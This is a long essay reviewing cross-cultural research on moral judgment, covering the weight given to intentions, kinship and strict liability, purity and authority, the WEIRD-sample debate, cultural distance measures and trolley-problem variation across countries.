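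This is a good reply to the charge that the answers weren't about morality, but it doesn't show that people in different places were judging the same case. In the discussion, Thom Scott-Phillips asked whether Barrett could consistently concede this and still report variation in moral judgment itself. As for the answers in the middle of the scale, the Yasawans can't have been giving the same answer to everything, because they were more lenient when the man was defending himself or fighting a fire.

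Better evidence comes from a larger study on the same island. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians (Fijians of Indian descent) and 561 Canadians and Americans. Yasawans follow what anthropologists call opacity of mind, a norm against speculating about what other people are thinking. Indo-Fijians live in the same country and also have strong family ties, but they don't have this norm.

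The researchers added failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none. People who judge mainly by intentions should rate a failed attempt as worse than an accident, and people who judge mainly by outcomes should rate it as less bad. The differences below are in points on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good).

| Group | Failed attempt compared with accident | Successful deliberate harm compared with accident |
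|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 less bad | 0.29 worse |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 worse | 1.36 worse |
| Canadians and Americans | 0.50 worse | 0.66 worse |

A tendency to give mild answers could shrink these differences, but it couldn't reverse the ranking of accidents and failed attempts. The reversal is small, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.38. The Yasawans still rated deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm, so they gave intention some weight, but less than the other groups did.

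Answers to the control questions complicate this. When asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans rated the accidents almost exactly in the middle of the scale, over a point less accidental than the other groups did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may be reluctant to believe that accidents happen, and note that beliefs about sorcery link even illness and death to someone's hidden intentions. If that is right, some of the Yasawans' harshness reflects doubt that the events in the story were accidental, rather than a view that accidents are no excuse. The Indo-Fijian answers are also hard to interpret, because this group rated the outcomes of the accidents as slightly positive for the victim, which would make leniency easy.

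In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them, and then judged a story. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who had listed actions. The Canadians showed no clear difference. McNamara and colleagues infer that Yasawans can weigh intentions but don't usually focus on them. The exercise also asked whether God would punish such thoughts, so it may instead have reminded the Yasawans, who were all Christian, that wicked thoughts are sinful. Under either explanation, a few minutes of reflection changed how much weight Yasawans gave a bad intention, which would be hard to explain if they had no concept of intention.

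### Kinship and strict liability

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, proposed an explanation for the pattern across the ten societies. Where extended families, clans and cousin marriage organise most of life, people may be able to predict what someone will do from their obligations alone, so they gain less from working out that person's private motives. Judging people by outcomes may also reduce conflict between clans. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans can agree that he did it but may never agree on whether he meant to, so a rule that ignores intention gives them one less thing to fight about.

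The test used an index of kinship intensity, which coders built from descriptions of local kinship practices. An ethnographer from each site wrote the description without knowing the hypothesis. In a society with average kinship intensity, people judged deliberate theft 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than accidental taking. Each standard deviation of additional kinship intensity reduced that gap by 0.53, so it would be about 0.41 in a society one standard deviation above average. The gap also narrowed with kinship intensity for hitting and poisoning. For hitting, this seems to be because people in kin-based societies judge accidents more harshly, since they judged deliberate blows about the same as people elsewhere did.

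Kinship varies only between societies, so this is a correlation across ten cases. The statistical model allows societies to differ in overall harshness, but not in how much weight they give intention for reasons unrelated to kinship, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow. Removing Los Angeles barely changed the result, so it doesn't depend on that one society. The Indo-Fijians seem not to fit the theory, because they rely heavily on kin but gave intention more weight than the North Americans did, though nobody has placed them on Curtin and colleagues' index.

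Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, meaning that a person is responsible for a harm whatever they intended or foresaw. The ethnographies contained enough information to code only 38 societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 (42%), absent in 12, and intermediate or unclear in 10. Among the Suku of Congo, a killer's side had to hand over two slaves whether the death was accidental or planned. The Nivkh of eastern Siberia had a duty to avenge even a wholly accidental killing.

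These examples show that strict liability was widespread, but not how common it was among the other 108 societies. Three quarters of the cases concerned deaths, so they provide little evidence about how people judged offenses like stealing a bag. Strict liability was somewhat more common in societies with intensive kinship, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true relationship could be the opposite.

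The coding also hides distinctions. The Northern Paiute, in the western United States, count as having strict liability because the victim's relatives demanded blood money for accidental killings as well as murders. But according to the same ethnographic passage, the relatives were more likely to accept payment when the death was an accident, so the killer's intention still mattered.

### Society or situation?

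In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) reject one interpretation of the ten-society study, which Barrett had published as lead author five years earlier. On that interpretation, each society has a general level of concern with mental states, high in Los Angeles and low on Yasawa. Barrett and Saxe accept that cultures differ, but think the weight of an intention depends on who is being judged, for what and why, and that cultures differ in how they treat particular situations.

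Barrett and Saxe argue, partly on statistical grounds, that context within societies matters much more than overall differences between societies. In the ten-society data, the interaction between misdeed and society explained about twice as much variance as the interaction between intention and society (0.64 against 0.26).

The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. The larger figure measures how much societies differ in how harshly they judge each misdeed, whatever the man intended. A society could be unusually hard on thieves and still give intention the same weight in every case. The relevant figures are the original paper's estimates of how much the weight of intention itself varies: 0.26 between societies, 0.25 between misdeeds, and 0.23 for particular combinations of the two (the last from a separate model). Roughly a third of that variation is then a general difference between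 societies, and the rest depends at least partly on the misdeed. These shares are rough because there were only ten societies and four misdeeds. But they suggest that Barrett and Saxe are right about the importance of context, and that there is also a real average difference between societies.

Their other evidence is that every society in the study excused some acts because of the reasons for them, though Curtin and colleagues note that nobody collected answers about excuses among the Himba. The Himba did, however, distinguish high from low intent in at least one of the original stories. Conversely, people in societies that supposedly focus on intentions often ignore them. Americans with no legal training tend to disregard intentions when judging someone who broke a speed limit or had sex with a person below the age of consent. According to Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental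 states*, English law can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, however hard the learner was trying.

The ethnographies contain the same mixture. The Gikuyu of Kenya treated murder and manslaughter alike, but Barrett and Saxe point out that their moral tradition also prizes honesty, courage and other personal qualities that people can't judge from outcomes alone. Kupfer and colleagues also cite Turkana cattle raiders, who discuss whether a man deserted out of cowardice before they punish him. Even the norm of opacity may reflect less indifference to intentions than it seems to. In court, the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea remind each other that nobody can know another person's thoughts, but they do so to cast doubt on someone's claims about their own intentions. The Yasawans' doubts about accidents would fit that attitude rather well.

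Barrett and Saxe also suggest that some apparent disagreements about intention are really about whether someone took enough care. Where water is scarce, putting any substance into a shared supply may seem reckless, so people may blame the man even though he thought the insecticide was harmless. People in Los Angeles might also blame recklessness but find his mistake more reasonable. As with jaywalking, a paired test can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from a difference in moral principle.

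### Incest, a broken bucket and the question being asked

Research in Madagascar illustrates how one society can both ignore and use intention. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork in three regions, where people believe that incest brings *loza*, or calamity, whether or not the couple knew they were related. Crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. A misfortune may be the first sign that a couple are distantly related.

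The anthropologists told a couple of people they knew a story about siblings who were separated at birth, met as adults and had sex. The listeners said the siblings were not at fault, because they didn't know they were related, but that the incest would still bring terrible misfortune on their children and families. By contrast, young people who knowingly start such a relationship despite their elders' warnings attract strong condemnation.

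So intention affects blame but not the calamity. The view about the calamity is more a belief about cause and effect than a moral judgment. Someone who believes that incest ruins crops can think the couple's ignorance irrelevant to the harvest, just as anyone thinks a cook's ignorance irrelevant to whether a poisonous mushroom kills. The moral question is who has to put things right, and intention doesn't decide that either, because large numbers of innocent people must take part in costly and sometimes dangerous rituals to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch hypothesize that incest threatens the whole order of kinship on which people's lives depend, so restoring it matters more than finding a culprit, and they propose testing this in other cultures.

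The same distinction applies to everyday damage. Astuti and Bloch asked a few people what would happen if someone broke a neighbour's bucket. They were told that the person would have to replace it, whether they had kicked it on purpose or stumbled over it. After an accident, the person would apologise and offer a new one. After a deliberate kick, there would be a fight, and the owner would take the culprit to the village assembly, which might order a payment on top of the replacement.

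These were informal conversations with a few people, and Astuti and Bloch say that their method doesn't produce evidence they can count, but it let them ask what would happen next. The questionnaire in the ten societies covered badness, punishment and reputation, but not who should compensate for the loss. Most of the ethnographic reports of strict liability concern what happened after a death, when revenge, punishment and compensation are hard to tell apart. Some of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of evidence may come from comparing answers to different questions.

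Other societies besides Madagascar also separate blame from repair. American courts award compensatory damages to make up for a victim's loss, and punitive damages to express outrage at conduct such as reckless indifference. Barrett and Saxe cite research in which Americans without legal training thought that accident victims should receive compensation whether or not anyone had meant to harm them. In Enga communities in Papua New Guinea, village courts disregard intention when they settle accidents and first offences, but they hand serious or repeat offenders over to formal courts, which require evidence of intention.

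In paired cases, then, whether a feature is relevant depends on the question asked. A tester might write two versions of the bucket story, one with a kick and one with a stumble. The people Astuti and Bloch spoke to would expect the same verdict on both if the question were whether the neighbour should get a new bucket, but different verdicts if it were whether the village assembly should punish anyone. A vaguer question, such as "What should happen now?", could cover both compensation and punishment, so even a validation panel drawn from a single Malagasy village could reasonably disagree about whether the kick was relevant.

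## Family ties, purity, authority and place

How much a family tie or friendship seems to count also depends on the question asked. The psychologist Joan Miller and her colleagues asked Indians and Americans whether people have a duty to help someone in need, and later asked what to do when such a duty conflicts with a rule of justice. Answers to the two questions give nearly opposite impressions of whether Indians or Americans take personal ties more seriously.

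### Duties to family and friends

In *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990) told 400 adults and children in the two countries about someone who failed to help a person in need. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. A third of the participants heard about a parent and child, a third about friends and a third about strangers. Indians tended to treat the failure as a moral matter in every case. Americans tended to do so only if the need was life-threatening, or if it was moderately serious and a parent had failed to help their own child. Otherwise they tended to see helping as a personal decision.

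The tie therefore made more difference to the Americans' judgments. For example, if a man refused to drive someone to hospital for a non-urgent operation, a typical American participant would probably see a duty if the patient was his child but a free choice if the patient was his friend, while a typical Indian participant would see a duty in both cases. It is more likely that the Indian participants needed so little to see a duty that they saw one in every case than that Americans care more about family. If so, the question couldn't reveal how much extra weight the Indian participants gave to a closer tie.

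Miller and Bersoff's 1992 study could show how much a personal tie matters because it set the tie against justice. In one story, a man has to bring the rings to his best friend's wedding, but a thief has taken his wallet and train ticket. He can get there on time only by taking a ticket from a stranger's coat. In such dilemmas, most Indian participants put the obligation to the friend or relative first, while most Americans put justice first. Presumably, few of the Indian participants would have let him steal a ticket for someone he barely knew, so the friendship seems to have determined their judgment.

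A person's role in the family can matter as much as the family tie itself. In *Moral Development in Culture*, the psychologist Wainryb describes research on family disagreements among the Druze, a religious community in the Middle East. When a man objected to his wife's or daughter's choice, participants reasoned about status and roles. When a wife or daughter objected to a man's choice, they said that she shouldn't interfere and that he was entitled to decide for himself. The cases are in effect a pair that differs in who objects to whom, and participants reached opposite verdicts. Wainryb reports similar findings from India, Colombia and Benin.

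But most of the Druze women and girls also called the father's or husband's demands unfair. They pointed out that a woman who refused might be divorced, thrown out of the house or beaten. Some people who said that she should give in may have been advising someone with little power to be prudent, rather than endorsing the man's authority. A tester who asked only "What should she do?" would record them as believing that his role is morally relevant. Also asking "Is his demand fair?" would show how many of the women thought it was unfair.

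### Offences that hurt nobody

In the 1980s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed an influential account of how people tell moral rules from conventions. On this account, moral rules concern harm, rights and justice, and even young children think these rules apply everywhere, whatever an authority says. Conventions, such as a school's rule about uniforms, bind only the people who live under them. If people everywhere draw the distinction this way, they should not consider harmless acts of disrespect or impurity morally wrong.

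Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987), in *Culture and moral development*, challenged this with interviews in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in India, and Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. The Indian participants were adults and children from Brahman and "Untouchable" families. The researchers asked about acts such as ignoring an accident victim, and about local rules on food, dress and the roles of men and women. One rule forbade widows to eat fish, and another forbade an eldest son to have his hair cut the day after his father's death. All the Indian groups treated such practices as universal moral obligations, whereas the Americans thought some were conventions.

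Turiel and two colleagues replied that the participants weren't judging the same act. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans didn't know about this belief and saw only an odd rule about diet. Both groups might agree that it is wrong to insult one's spouse and disagree only about the effects of eating fish, which would make their apparent moral disagreement a factual one.

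One could test this by telling both groups that fish has no effect on desire and asking again. If people in Bhubaneswar then allowed the widow to eat fish, their objection had rested on that factual belief; if they still condemned her, it had rested on something else, possibly another factual belief. The reply also leaves much moral disagreement in place. Someone in Hyde Park could accept that the husband's spirit exists, and that a new lover would offend it, and still deny that a widow owes a dead man her chastity. The belief about fish explains why the two groups disagree about whether she may eat it, but it doesn't show that they share a view of marriage.

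*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports a study designed to meet this objection. The researchers wrote stories that people in Brazil and the United States would find offensive but that involved no obvious victim. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. In a third, a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave. Two more involve private sexual acts. Interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also described two countries, one where people often do the act and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. A participant who called one of the customs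 bad was treating the act as wrong everywhere.

The 360 participants came from Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in its wealthier south; and Philadelphia. In each city the researchers interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high social class, and the same numbers of low social class. The high-status adults were all university students. The table gives the share of cases in which adults judged an act wrong everywhere, counting only cases in which they had said that the act hurt nobody but would bother them.

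| City | Low-status adults | University students |
|---|---|---|
| Recife | 76% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre | 79% | 28% |
| Philadelphia | 60% | 10% |

Class made a bigger difference than country. The gap between the two columns is at least 43 points in every city, while the largest gap between cities within a column is 23. Haidt and colleagues observe that the students in Philadelphia had more in common with Brazilian students than with poorer people in their own city. A researcher who interviewed only students would have found three fairly similar cities. But all the low-status participants in Philadelphia were Black and most were Baptist, while all the high-status ones were White, so the study can't separate the effect of income from those of education, religion or race.

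The table also bears on Turiel's reply. If poorer participants condemned these acts because they saw more harm in them, the gap between the classes should shrink when answers that mentioned harm are excluded. Across all answers, the gaps were 44 points in Recife, 35 in Porto Alegre and 49 in Philadelphia. With those answers excluded, they were 43, 51 and 50. Beliefs about harm therefore explain little or none of the difference.

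The dog story shows this in a single case. About 65 of the 180 adults judged eating the dog wrong everywhere, but only about 18 mentioned a possible victim outside the family, so at least 47 condemned the act everywhere without citing harm to anyone outside the family. Some of them may have worried about the family's health, since 23% of all the adults thought the family might be harming itself. But Turiel's own school regards an act that mainly affects the person who does it as a private matter, so by its standards that worry shouldn't make the act morally wrong. One question about harm can't uncover every relevant belief, and a participant might have assumed, without saying so, that people who eat their pets become callous. However, the interviewers did count unusual victims when people named them, including the mother's spirit and the flag.

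Condemning an act can also lead people to believe it is harmful. One boy who disapproved of cleaning with the flag suggested, hesitantly, that the rags might block the drain. If he had learned that they wouldn't, he would probably have looked for another reason. So even when two people do disagree about the facts, settling the facts may not lead them to the same moral judgment.

The groups also seemed to differ in how they interpreted their own disgust. Adults in Philadelphia were the most likely to say the acts would bother them, yet the students there were the least likely to condemn them. In the seven groups that usually condemned the acts, verdicts about other countries matched feelings of being bothered in 70% of cases and perceptions of harm in 56%. In the four groups that usually tolerated them (the three sets of students and the high-status children in Philadelphia), the figures were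 55% for being bothered and 66% for harm. Members of these four groups apparently thought their disgust was their own problem and not a reason to condemn the acts.

The children's results are harder to use. Low-status children in Recife judged nearly every offensive act wrong everywhere, but 87% of them also judged breaking a school uniform rule wrong everywhere, and 80% judged eating with one's hands that way. They may have thought the interviewer was testing whether they were good children. Haidt and colleagues had worried about this and gave all the children a warm-up explaining that it is acceptable for some customs to differ, but this evidently was not enough in Recife.

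Religious outlook divides people within countries too. For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, the psychologist Jensen interviewed 80 middle-aged adults in India and the United States. In both countries, religiously orthodox participants gave more reasons about sacredness and sin, while progressive participants gave more about individual rights and harm. People therefore disagree about the moral relevance of purity within each country as well as between the two. A researcher who recruited only one group in each country, such as temple-goers in one and university students in the other, could easily mistake a difference in religious outlook for a national difference.

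### Distance, time and an authority's approval

On Turiel's account, people think that moral rules hold everywhere and regardless of authority. A serious harm such as theft should therefore seem just as wrong to them when it happened long ago or far away, or when a local leader approves of it. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested this prediction against a rival idea from evolutionary theory. On the evolutionary view, condemning someone takes effort and can make enemies, and it benefits the condemner mainly through their reputation among neighbours, so people should condemn distant acts less severely and follow the lead of influential people nearby.

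The 237 participants rated seven acts, including a man's unprovoked beating of his wife, on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated each act again as if it had happened long ago, as if it had happened far away, and as if an authority had approved of it. Distance in time and distance in place each made the ratings less severe in all seven societies. An authority's approval did so in four, with weaker trends in the same direction in the other three. The effects were strongest in the Ukrainian village and weakest among the Yasawans, with the Californians in between.

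Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that only a minority of participants had softened any given rating, and that even fewer had stopped calling the act wrong. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that their theory predicts milder condemnation, not approval. They added that random changes would have produced about as many harsher ratings as milder ones. Milder ratings outnumbered harsher ones by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for time and eleven to one for distance.

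Those ratios are less impressive than they look, because the analysis covered only acts that a participant had already rated "bad" or "extremely bad", and someone who starts at "extremely bad" can't become any harsher. Even careless answers would have produced more softening than hardening. But carelessness wouldn't easily explain why the ratio was so much higher for distance than for authority. When Fessler and colleagues reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", as their critics had wanted, the pattern held in six of the seven societies.

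A later comparison shows the size of these effects more clearly. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) recruited 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, who rated six of the same stories on a nine-point scale, where 1 means extremely bad and 5 means neither good nor bad. The original acts received almost the same average rating in Seoul (2.01) and Los Angeles (1.98). The table shows how far each change moved the average rating towards neutral.

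| Change to the story | Seoul | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Local leaders say that such acts are "not bad" | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| It happened in a distant society | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| It happened in the distant past | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Time and distance had about twice as much effect in Seoul, but authority had about the same effect in both cities. The two groups started from the same point, so the limits of the scale can't easily explain the contrast. But the effects are small. Even the largest shift left the average at 2.64, well on the bad side of neutral.

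This makes the results easier to reconcile with evidence that people hold universal moral standards. *Folk Moral Objectivism* reports that participants usually judged an unjust harm to be objectively wrong, both in their own society and beyond it, but did so much less often when the harm was not unjust. A person can believe that wife-beating is wrong everywhere and still be angrier about a case nearby.

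Participants may also use distance to infer facts that the story leaves out. If they hear that a man beat his wife long ago, in another society, they may assume that nobody there had ever taught him that it was wrong, or that his neighbours did the same. That would be a reason to blame him less, even for someone who gives no weight to distance itself. Some participants may have reported what people at that time and place would have thought, rather than their own judgement. The researchers doubt this, partly because people tend to romanticise the past, yet participants judged past acts more leniently. But someone can romanticise the past and still know that people used to tolerate wife-beating. Stating in both versions that everyone there condemned the practice would help to separate these explanations.

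The Yasawans have hereditary ranks and clans, but a leader's approval had no clear effect on their moral judgments. Research on children in Israel also doesn't fit the common assumption that traditional societies defer most to authority. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) reports that secular Jewish children thought a moral violation was less bad if the law permitted it, while children from traditional Arab villages condemned violations even when they were permitted. The source of the permission may matter, since a villager who would disregard a national law might listen to a religious leader. Neither study compares the two, so anyone testing whether authority is morally relevant in a society has to specify whose authority they mean.

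### Two attempts at a general map

Measuring overall moral agreement requires studying several features together. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral comments on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a display of dominance.

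This is strong evidence that the seven behaviours rarely count against a person. It is compatible with almost any amount of disagreement about particular cases, because the behaviours often conflict. The man who needs a train ticket must choose between helping his friend and respecting a stranger's property, and both are on the list. Suppose one participant gives friendship a weight of 3 and property a weight of 2, and another reverses the weights. Both would tell an ethnographer that loyalty and honesty are good, but they would give opposite verdicts on the theft.

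In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues measured the strength of people's values directly. They developed a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how well general statements describe their views, such as that the body is like a temple and houses something sacred. It covers care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The main comparison covered 3,902 people in 19 countries. Countries differed in how the six values related to one another and in which values were most closely connected to the rest.

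Unlike the ethnographic survey, the questionnaire can show that people in one country endorse purity more strongly than people in another. But participants can agree strongly with every statement, because endorsing loyalty doesn't require them to rate equality lower, and two people with identical scores might still disagree about the train ticket. The statements are also more abstract than any case. The students in Philadelphia who were disgusted by the family that ate its dog, but wouldn't condemn it, could have had quite different ideas of what it means to treat the body as a temple.

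## How well findings from Western samples hold elsewhere

The Philadelphia students, who tolerated acts that disgusted them, differed from most of the other groups in that study, but they are typical of the people psychologists recruit. *The weirdest people in the world?* cites an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples were entirely undergraduates on psychology courses. On these figures, an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

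These proportions have changed little. According to *Global minds and local contexts*, the American share was 67% in a later check of the same six journals. More participants than before came from other English-speaking and Western European countries, which are much like the places psychologists were already studying.

### The argument about WEIRD samples

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan accept that generalising from a narrow sample would be reasonable if researchers had independent evidence that populations vary little on the trait being studied, or if the sample sat near the middle of the human range, so that any errors would be modest. Their review compares people in industrialised and small-scale societies, then Westerners with other industrialised populations, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally university-educated Americans with other Americans. On topics from visual illusions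 to fairness and moral reasoning, participants from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies are often at one end of the range.

The three psychologists expect humans everywhere to have a great deal in common, but they argue that nobody can identify what people share by studying one unusual group. A moral finding from Ohio might also hold in Osaka and Ouagadougou, but the Ohio data can't show that it does.

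*Beyond Behavior* agrees that psychology needs more varied samples, but warns that the label "WEIRD" could revive the old habit of dividing the world in two, when migration and mixed cultural backgrounds are central to many people's lives. Turning the label into a variable can also cause problems, as it did in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Its teams scored each country on the five traits in the acronym and split the countries into two groups at the average score. Only three of the 28 effects differed reliably between the groups, and other researchers have cited the project as evidence about how much culture matters.

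Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), who include the three people who wrote the original review, dispute that use of it in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. The split put Chile in the same half as Germany and Sweden but in a different half from Uruguay. It also classed a university in the United Arab Emirates as "not rich", although the university has gold-plated pillars. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and 39% of them were in the United States. In the paper's simulations, a project with this design often missed real cultural differences.

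But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the actual Many Labs 2 data with better measures of culture, the effects of culture grew only slightly and the project's conclusions barely changed. About half of the 28 effects had failed to replicate, which left little for culture to alter, so the project is weak evidence either way. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also say that the acronym WEIRD was meant to raise awareness, not to explain why societies differ.

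### Distance between countries and variety within them

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, replaced the two-way split between WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies with a continuous measure of cultural distance. They adapted the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure the share of genetic variation that lies between two populations rather than within them. Instead of gene variants, they used answers to the World Values Survey from 170,247 people in 80 countries.

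For a single yes-or-no question, the distance between the two countries is (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>g</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>. Here *H*<sub>T</sub> is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries combined give different answers, and *H*<sub>g</sub> is the chance that two people drawn at random from the same country do.

Suppose two thirds of people answer yes to a question in one country and one third do in another of equal size. In the combined population half answer yes, so two random people disagree half the time. Two random people from the same country disagree 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or four ninths, of the time. The distance between the countries is (½ − 4⁄9) / ½, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if both countries gave the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. The published figures are averages over many questions.

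| Country | Cultural distance from the United States |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 |
| Singapore | 0.038 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 |
| India | 0.093 |
| Japan | 0.115 |
| Sweden | 0.115 |
| Norway | 0.124 |
| China | 0.150 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 |
| Egypt | 0.234 |

Norway comes out slightly further from the United States than Japan does, and Singapore closer than Britain. Two countries at the same distance from the United States can also be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are both a little over 0.1 from the United States, but they are 0.261 apart, more than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

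Even at the larger figures, most of the variation is within countries. If a question divided Americans and Chinese symmetrically, a distance of 0.15 would mean that about 69% said yes in one country and 31% in the other. Someone who guessed a stranger's answer from their nationality would be wrong nearly a third of the time, and more often for most pairs that include the United States. Some questions divide the two countries much more sharply than average, and others hardly at all.

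Large countries also vary by region. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Indian regions differ from one another more than India as a whole differs from the United States. An American researcher, used to regions that barely differ, could easily underestimate how much depends on where in India a sample comes from. Countries also vary by class, which mattered more than country in the study of harmless offences in Brazil and Philadelphia.

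People in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale whatever they think, so Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" in their measure. This removes a source of error, but also removes real differences in degree, which made up most of the differences between countries in the Moral Machine. People in two countries could therefore be close on this measure and still give quite different weights to age or status.

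It is also unclear whether WEIRD people really are outliers. Cultural distance from the United States correlates with many established measures of cultural difference (−0.51 with individualism, for example), while distance from China correlates with far fewer. This may be because Americans are unusual, or because psychologists from WEIRD countries chose to study traits on which other people seemed different from them. In the second case, a discipline based in Beijing would have studied other traits and found China unusual. Muthukrishna and colleagues think that both explanations could be true and that only a more varied set of researchers and samples could settle the question.

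### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The trolley problem is a Western invention, but researchers have tried it in so many countries that it is a good test of which findings hold elsewhere. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues presented three versions in a separate section of the Moral Machine website. In each, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one.

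In the Switch case, a car is heading towards five people, and a man can divert it onto a side track where one person is standing. In the Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the car saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In the Footbridge case, he has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path. In each case, saving the five kills one person. The cases differ in whether that death is a side effect or the means of saving the five, and in whether the man has to use force on the victim.

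About 70,000 website visitors answered three versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In the average country, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

Smaller studies had left the first part of that order in doubt. Many Labs 2 included the same three cases in 19 countries. People significantly preferred Switch to Loop in 11 of them, where the typical sample was about 150 people per case. In six others, with about 60 people per case, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. In the remaining two, with about 40 people per case, it was in the opposite direction. Chance is a better explanation for those two reversals than culture, because the difference between the cases is small and the samples were tiny.

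The larger dataset also helps to distinguish whether the gaps differ between countries by chance or because of culture. If the differences were only chance, countries' results should converge as the samples grow. Countries' estimates of the gap between Switch and Loop did converge, which suggests that this gap is much the same everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more among the countries with large samples. Awad and colleagues infer that culture strongly affects how people respond to pushing someone off a bridge.

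### Why the East–West gap looked so large

Countries also differ in how willing people are to sacrifice anyone at all. Earlier studies found that participants in China or Japan accept the sacrifice less often than Americans do, and Awad and colleagues found the same difference. But the United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice, and China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least willing, so these comparisons are weaker evidence of a general difference between East and West than many readers took them to be.

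Suppose acceptance ranges from 70% to 86% in Western countries, with an average of 78%, and from 58% to 82% in Eastern ones, with an average of 70%. A study of the most willing Western country and the least willing Eastern one would report a gap of 28 points, although the averages are only 8 points apart. (These numbers are invented, but the real comparison has the same flaw.)

The two-way division fails badly for Vietnam, which had the highest acceptance of pushing the man in Footbridge of all 42 countries, at just over 62%. Overall cultural distance would also have predicted the wrong result, because Vietnam is further from the United States than China is on that measure.

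Awad and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. In other experiments, Western participants trusted people less if they endorsed the sacrifice. Where friendships are few and last for life, a friend lost over an unpopular opinion is hard to replace, so people may learn not to hold such opinions. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with acceptance at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The associations remained after the researchers adjusted for individualism, national income and religiosity.

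The correlations among Asian countries alone were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but the published significance levels imply that they come from just six countries, and the plausible range for Loop runs from 0.05 to 0.98. The theory also depends on people in low-mobility societies distrusting those who accept the sacrifice, which researchers had shown only in the West. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that one could have predicted the opposite, since people who must keep competing for new friends might have the most need to seem trustworthy. The website didn't show visitors' answers to their friends, so any social pressure must have shaped what visitors thought, or at least what they were used to saying.

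Like the people who answered the car dilemmas, the visitors were mostly young, male and college-educated, so the common order is well established for young, educated internet users but less certain for older people.

### Pulling a lever and pushing with a pole

Footbridge differs from Switch in more than one way, so the website can't show which difference people respond to. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries and grouped the countries into the Moral Machine's Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

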